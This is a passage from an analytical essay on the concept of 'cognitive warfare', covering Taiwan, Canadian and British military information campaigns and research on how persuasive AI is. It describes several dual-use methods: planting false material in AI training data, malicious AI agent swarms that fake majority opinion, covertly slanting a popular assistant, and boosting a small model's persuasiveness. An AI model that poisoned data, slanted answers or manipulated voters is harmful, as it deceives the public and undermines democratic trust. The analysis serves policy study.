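During the 2023 presidential campaign, aides to the DPP's candidate, William Lai, formed a "Task Force to Combat Cognitive Warfare", an anonymous party insider told the Taipei Times (2023). The insider blamed opposition parties and certain media outlets for the attacks on Lai, and did not mention Beijing. Some of the attacks were rumors, such as the claim that Lai's sons held US residence permits. Others were ordinary campaign criticism, including of crime in the city where he had been mayor and of his grasp of foreign affairs.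 The task force responded with clarifications and memes rather than censorship. But if the insider's account is right, the party applied a military term to its domestic rivals' campaigning.

A second case is less clear. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that in June 2025 DPP legislators accused the KMT of conducting "cognitive warfare" for Beijing against their colleague Puma Shen. China had announced sanctions against a company run by Shen's father. The DPP alleged that Chinese state media, Taiwanese outlets and politicians had passed the attacks along. The KMT replied that Shen treated every exchange with China as suspect while his own father did business there, which Shen denied.

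In *The Challenges Taiwan Faces in Cognitive Warfare*, Commander Jeremy Chen, a Taiwanese naval officer, reports critics' view that the DPP reflexively labels unwelcome messages cognitive warfare and so avoids examining its own policies. The party answers that it must separate genuine criticism from Chinese influence, and points to Taiwan's lively opposition media. In Domino Theory's *Free Speech vs National Security*, Taiwanese editor Brian Hioe says that when plans to admit Indian migrant workers provoked racist reactions, the previous DPP government tried to dismiss the reactions as Chinese disinformation. He also thinks the DPP has a reason for restraint, because it presents free speech as what distinguishes Taiwan from China.

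The concern would be more serious if the label carried legal force. In 2026, DPP lawmakers proposed a bill that would define cognitive warfare as the spreading of false or misleading information by "foreign or hostile forces" with intent to disrupt government, social stability or the constitutional order. According to the Taipei Times (2026), internet companies aware of such activity would have to hand over data and restrict or remove content once intelligence agencies notified them. The lawmakers compared the effect of these tactics to that of military attacks. This comparison is a securitizing move in support of new powers, although a proposed bill does not yet amount to an exceptional measure.

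The definition requires hostile intent, but the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, already lists "doubts about the US" among the narratives it says Beijing manufactures. A Taiwanese voter may doubt American promises for good reasons. If Chinese accounts repeat those doubts, an official would have to decide whether to remove only those accounts or all posts that express the same opinion.

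### Military methods at home in Canada and Britain

Canada's armed forces went further than Taiwan's politicians, though without using the term "cognitive warfare". In April 2020 the command responsible for military operations drew up a pandemic information campaign to strengthen the government's messages and prevent civil disobedience, with techniques similar to those it had used in Afghanistan. The forces had already acknowledged that their doctrine for such operations was meant for adversaries and had limited application at home.

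General Jonathan Vance, then chief of the defence staff, shut the campaign down after advisers questioned whether it was legal and ethical. An investigator found that nobody had approved it and that officers had seen the pandemic as a "unique opportunity" to test such techniques on Canadians, according to a 2021 Ottawa Citizen article, *Military leaders saw pandemic as unique opportunity to test propaganda techniques*. The plan was milder than this sounds. Its stated aims included reducing fear and promoting a "rational fact-based response", and VICE's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Salivating Over a Canadian Military Psy-Op Report* judged it less nefarious than many would assume.

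Military personnel also used personal accounts and home computers to gather information about Canadians, in breach of intelligence rules, as CBC News' *How Canadian military members violated intelligence-gathering rules during COVID-19* (2026) revealed. Some activities continued for six months after Vance's spoken order, until he put it in writing. The rule-breaking is well documented, but no one has shown that the campaign changed what Canadians believed or did.

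The British evidence is thinner. Forces News' *Army 'monitoring of UK citizens' social media posts' to be investigated* reported that the campaign group Big Brother Watch, relying on a whistleblower, had alleged that soldiers of the Army's 77th Brigade collected citizens' tweets about Covid-19, and that the defence secretary had promised to investigate. The government confirmed that the brigade had supported a civilian department's work against disinformation. It said that the Army had studied publicly available data to assess trends, according to The National's *British Army 'monitored citizens' social media posts during pandemic'* (2023). Counter-disinformation units also flagged posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, according to the Law Gazette, but several of those units were civilian, so this does not show that soldiers flagged his posts.

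Abandoning the term would not have prevented any of this, since both armies were using older methods under older names. But the Canadian campaign was stopped because Vance's advisers could invoke a distinction between foreign adversaries and the public at home. That distinction would be harder to defend under a doctrine that treats all of society as contested ground.

### The case for keeping a security frame

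Defenders of the concept point out that the foreign campaigns are real. Chinese operations against Taiwan now aim less to promote particular stories than to deepen partisan divisions and distrust of the government, according to FPRI's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026). A phone survey by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab found that people's political beliefs correlate with where they get their information, although people may also choose sources that suit beliefs they already hold. Some defenders go much further, such as Gershaneck (2026), who describes Beijing's aim as "mind control" in *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*. The more modest claim that the campaigns are real is enough to justify a response, but a government can still overreact.

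Most of what NATO proposes is defensive. It recommends media literacy, critical thinking and stronger social trust, none of which requires treating citizens as combatants. Devidal agrees that most existing strategies concern resilience or performance, but he warns that defensive research can easily be used for attack.

The defenders' most practical argument is that somebody has to be responsible for tracking foreign interference. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that other offices would absorb the functions of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had earlier uncovered an Iranian-backed operation against Donald Trump. According to Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, the center was the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign interference, because the administration had already shut related units at the State Department, the Department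 of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department. The Brennan Center describes the result of scattering the intelligence center's duties as "fragmentation". A former election security specialist who resigned after his agency froze its election work told CNN (2026) that the loss of partnerships was "a tragedy".

This only partly supports the defenders. The administration justified the closures partly as an end to government censorship of Americans, so distrust of the security frame had helped to bring them about. An office with narrower powers and clearer limits might have been harder to attack. Closing civilian offices also left more of the work to the military and the intelligence services, which is what critics of militarization fear. Intelligence officials were later assigned to coordinate the response to election threats (The Record, *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response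 to election threats*). In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cyber and intelligence agencies to make election defense a priority (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*).

In June 2026 Representative Kat Cammack proposed an Office of Cognitive Security inside the Pentagon. It is unclear whether the House adopted the proposal. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Cammack, 2026) would have the office coordinate the Defense Department's work against foreign influence. The defense secretary would have to send the congressional defense committees an unclassified strategy every year, with a classified annex if needed, which would give Congress someone to hold accountable. The amendment gives the office no power to remove anything from the internet.

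One of its duties, however, would be to assess disinformation and propaganda directed against service members, military families and "national security interests of the United States". Unlike the first duty listed, which is limited to influence by foreign adversaries, this one does not contain the word "foreign", so it could cover an American pacifist who urged soldiers to refuse deployment.

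## Do the criticisms apply to AI-enabled persuasion?

AI persuasion makes it harder for officials to separate foreign influence from ordinary politics, because a candidate, a charity and a foreign intelligence service can all use the same chatbot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Researchers have also measured how far these systems change people's opinions, which provides some data for testing the charge of exaggeration.

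### Machines as targets and as weapons

Krewson counts "machine cognition" as a target, so an attack on software can be cognitive warfare even if it deceives no person directly. One method is to plant false material where AI assistants will learn from it. The researcher Almira Osmanović Thunström told SEE Check, a network of fact-checkers in southeastern Europe, that anything repeated often enough in the data "will become a fact". People who trust the assistant would then hear the falsehood from a source they don't associate with any government.

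PsyOps doctrine deals with human audiences, so it does not cover this well. But "machine cognition" is very broad. An enemy who sends a drone a fake satellite signal also misleads a machine, and armed forces already call that electronic warfare. Unless NATO says which machine errors count as cognitive, the term could cover most attacks on computers.

AI persuasion systems may also count as autonomous weapons, depending on the definition. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) examine the definition that the Pentagon and the Red Cross broadly share: a weapon system that can select and engage targets without further human input. They point out that a chatbot would fit this definition if it chose foreign civilians online and posted messages tailored to them. They think it is unhelpful to group such a chatbot with a missile-armed drone, but they also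 fault a rival definition for requiring physical force, because this excludes cyberattacks and cognitive warfare. They propose a basic definition to which officials can add features as needed, and they leave open whether to include influence systems.

Whether governments regulate persuasive chatbots as weapons matters because the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians but not attempts to persuade them. Under such rules, using a chatbot to talk to a civilian would start to look like an unlawful attack, unless lawyers accepted a kind of weapon that soldiers may aim at civilians.

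### What Russian accounts achieved in 2016

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) provides a baseline from before chatbots that helps judge whether anyone is inflating the threat. The Internet Research Agency, an organization closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times and collected the posts in their timelines to compare each person's exposure with changes in that person's views.

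The researchers estimate that at least 32 million American users could have seen posts from Russian accounts in the eight months before the election. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, who mostly favored Donald Trump already, were exposed to about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average timeline contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

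The study shows correlations on a single platform, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect. It also does not cover Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails, which journalists reported widely. Still, it is good evidence that the number of people who might have seen a campaign is a poor guide to its influence.

### What a conversation with AI achieves

Conversations with AI do change opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Their ratings moved by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation.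 The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move ratings by 15.9 points. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in Nature the same month. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points toward that candidate.

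The models in the British experiments persuaded best when they made many factual claims. Telling a model to provide information made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, and worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. This fits poorly with Krewson's view that logic drives at most 15% of human thinking and that emotion is the main weakness. But it does not show that people weighed the evidence well. Automated fact-checks rated 19% of the models' claims inaccurate overall, and almost 30% in the most persuasive conditions.

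Giving the models personal information about a participant, such as age, politics and reasons for holding a view, made them only slightly more persuasive, by 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Green's definition of cognitive warfare depends on profiling, so this result counts against it. Stolen records could still help an attacker decide whom to approach or blackmail, which the experiments did not test.

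In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled human persuaders. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat them by 4.6 points. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and in a separate test it raised over three times as much extra money for Save the Children as canvassers did. The advantage seems to come from the number of claims the models made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers held the models to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and only tied with the debaters, whom the researchers had coached in the meantime. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

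Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, the shift from talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. It is impressive that a single 14-minute chat still had any effect months later, but anyone trying to win an election this way would have to reach voters shortly before they voted or keep talking to them.

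### From one conversation to a whole country

These experiments measure the effect on people who talk to a persuasive model. The effect on a whole public also depends on how many people do so:

average national shift = average shift per person reached × share of the public reached

The table applies this to the 2026 results.

| Share of the public that has the conversation | National shift at once (12.9 points per person) | National shift after 5 to 10 months (1.9 points per person) |
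|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 points | 0.02 points |
| 10% | 1.3 points | 0.19 points |
| 50% | 6.5 points | 0.95 points |

These figures are points on a 100-point agreement scale, not shares of the vote. The calculation assumes that everyone responds as paid survey participants did and that the other side has no chatbot.

For a campaign that has to recruit its own audience, the 1% row is the realistic one. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If 130 million American adults saw the advertisement, about 1.1 million would have such a conversation. In one of their experiments, support for a policy was still about 5 percentage points higher after five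 weeks. At that rate, the campaign would win over about 57,000 people, or 0.04% of those who saw the advertisement.

Scaling up the trial's spending gives a total cost of roughly $4 million, which a foreign state could easily afford. In a very close election, 57,000 votes could matter if they fell in the right places. Cheaper AI would barely reduce that cost, because running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, while finding someone willing to talk cost between $2.59 and $3.63.

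Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for conventional video advertising. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that advertisements work only 1% as well in real life as in a survey, while chatbots work equally well in both. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbot.

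Wider deployment would matter much more than cheaper AI. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. A chatbot company, or a government able to give it orders, could slant the answers without recruiting anyone, which would move the calculation toward the bottom row of the table. Each conversation would probably have less effect than one designed to persuade, but people might have many of them, and researchers do not yet know whether the effects add up.

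### Swarms, skeptics and real campaigns

Evidence from real campaigns is much weaker than evidence from experiments. Krewson's main example of AI in use is GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to state security agencies. According to leaked documents, its system tracks online debates, profiles users and generates propaganda. It recommended messages to weaken the DPP in Taiwan's 2024 elections. The DPP kept the presidency and lost its majority in the legislature, but neither result shows what effect the messages had. Krewson concedes that not all of these operations were decisive.

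Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues give a more worrying forecast in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (*Science*, 2026). They describe swarms of AI agents (programs that act with little supervision) that keep stable identities, join online communities and coordinate with one another. A swarm would not need anybody to agree to a debate, because it could make a fringe opinion look like the majority view, and people often adjust their opinions to what they think others believe. It could also fill the internet with text that later AI models learn from.

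If they are right, counting conversations underestimates the danger. Chen and colleagues also concede that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than using chatbots. AI text can persuade without a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by about 7 points, but those readers were paid to take part. A swarm's posts would have to compete for attention with news media and politicians, as the Russian accounts did in 2016. The article describes what swarms might do but does not measure their effect on opinion.

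Felix Simon and Sacha Altay take the skeptical side in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025). They cite a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were seriously concerned about AI and the spread of false information, and 79% about the manipulation of public opinion. Skeptics reply that false stories were already plentiful, cheap to produce, and available to anyone who wanted them, so producing more changes little. This argument is convincing for fake articles but less so for conversation, which governments could not previously offer to millions of people at once.

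Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will still read little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. They think AI's greatest effects are to make monitoring and propaganda easier for groups that previously lacked the capacity, and to let states that control AI development build their preferred narratives into it.

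Some campaigns may aim at distrust instead of persuasion. Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor (2026), in *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare*, cite research suggesting that even a deepfake that fools nobody can make people more suspicious of genuine recordings. They defend the concept of cognitive warfare but accept that social networks mostly amplify divisions a society already has. The persuasion experiments measured agreement with policies, support for candidates and donations, so they do not settle whether campaigns can cause distrust. A lasting loss of trust would also be hard to trace to one campaign, for the reasons Livieratos gives.

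### Is persuasion a catastrophic risk?

AI companies have faced a version of the securitization question, which is whether to treat persuasion as a security threat. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework listed persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI systems acting autonomously. The framework barred the company from releasing a model with a high enough risk rating. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues object that the rating relied mainly on people's judgments of how persuasive the model's messages were, and that such judgments rarely match how much messages change minds.

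In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category. It said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on rules against using its products to manipulate political views, and on investigations of misuse. In securitization theory, this is desecuritization, the return of an issue from emergency measures to ordinary rules.

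Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities that its safety framework tracks. Some outside evaluators also treat persuasion as a major risk. In tests described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), nearly all the models changed the opinion of a voter played by another AI model in the intended direction more than half the time. Because no human voters were involved, the result is weak evidence of how well the models would persuade people.

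Neither approach works against an attacker who avoids the companies' products. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anybody can download and used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of the much larger GPT-4o. A foreign intelligence service could do the same without following any company's rules.

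### The four objections

The criticism of vagueness doesn't apply to AI persuasion as researchers study it. They specify who talked to which model, for how long and how much opinions changed, so two informed people can agree on what happened. The criticism does apply when somebody calls the conversation cognitive warfare. A hostile government could use the same fact-heavy technique that raised money for Save the Children, and under NATO's definition only the purpose would distinguish the two uses.

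The criticism that the concept is redundant is partly fair. A state that uses chatbots to change foreign opinion is conducting PsyOps or political warfare. *Cognitive Warfare in Historical Perspective* (2025) places AI campaigns in a tradition going back to the propaganda of the world wars, and identifies scale, speed and personalization as the new features. Speed did matter in the experiments, since AI lost its advantage when researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, but personalization added less than a point. Holding a separate conversation with each of a million people is a new method, but Kennan's definition of political warfare as all means short of war already covers it.

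The objection about securitization holds, and AI makes it stronger. Domestic candidates, companies and charities have reasons to use persuasive AI, so a military label could cover far more ordinary politics than it did when the main worry was foreign accounts. OpenAI's policy change shows that an organization can forbid misuse without treating persuasion as an emergency, although it does not show that the rules work. Testing how persuasive a model is doesn't raise the same problem, because it can be done without naming an enemy or giving anyone new powers.

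The charge of threat inflation is fair for some claims about AI but not others. AI can change political opinions, and in text conversations it can do so better than expert humans. But Krewson exaggerates in suggesting that people may soon wake up to find their thoughts "no longer our own". The evidence does not show a campaign reaching enough people, often enough, to shift opinion across a country. That could change if a government or company deliberately slanted a popular assistant, because the assistant would already have the audience that influence campaigns struggle to find.
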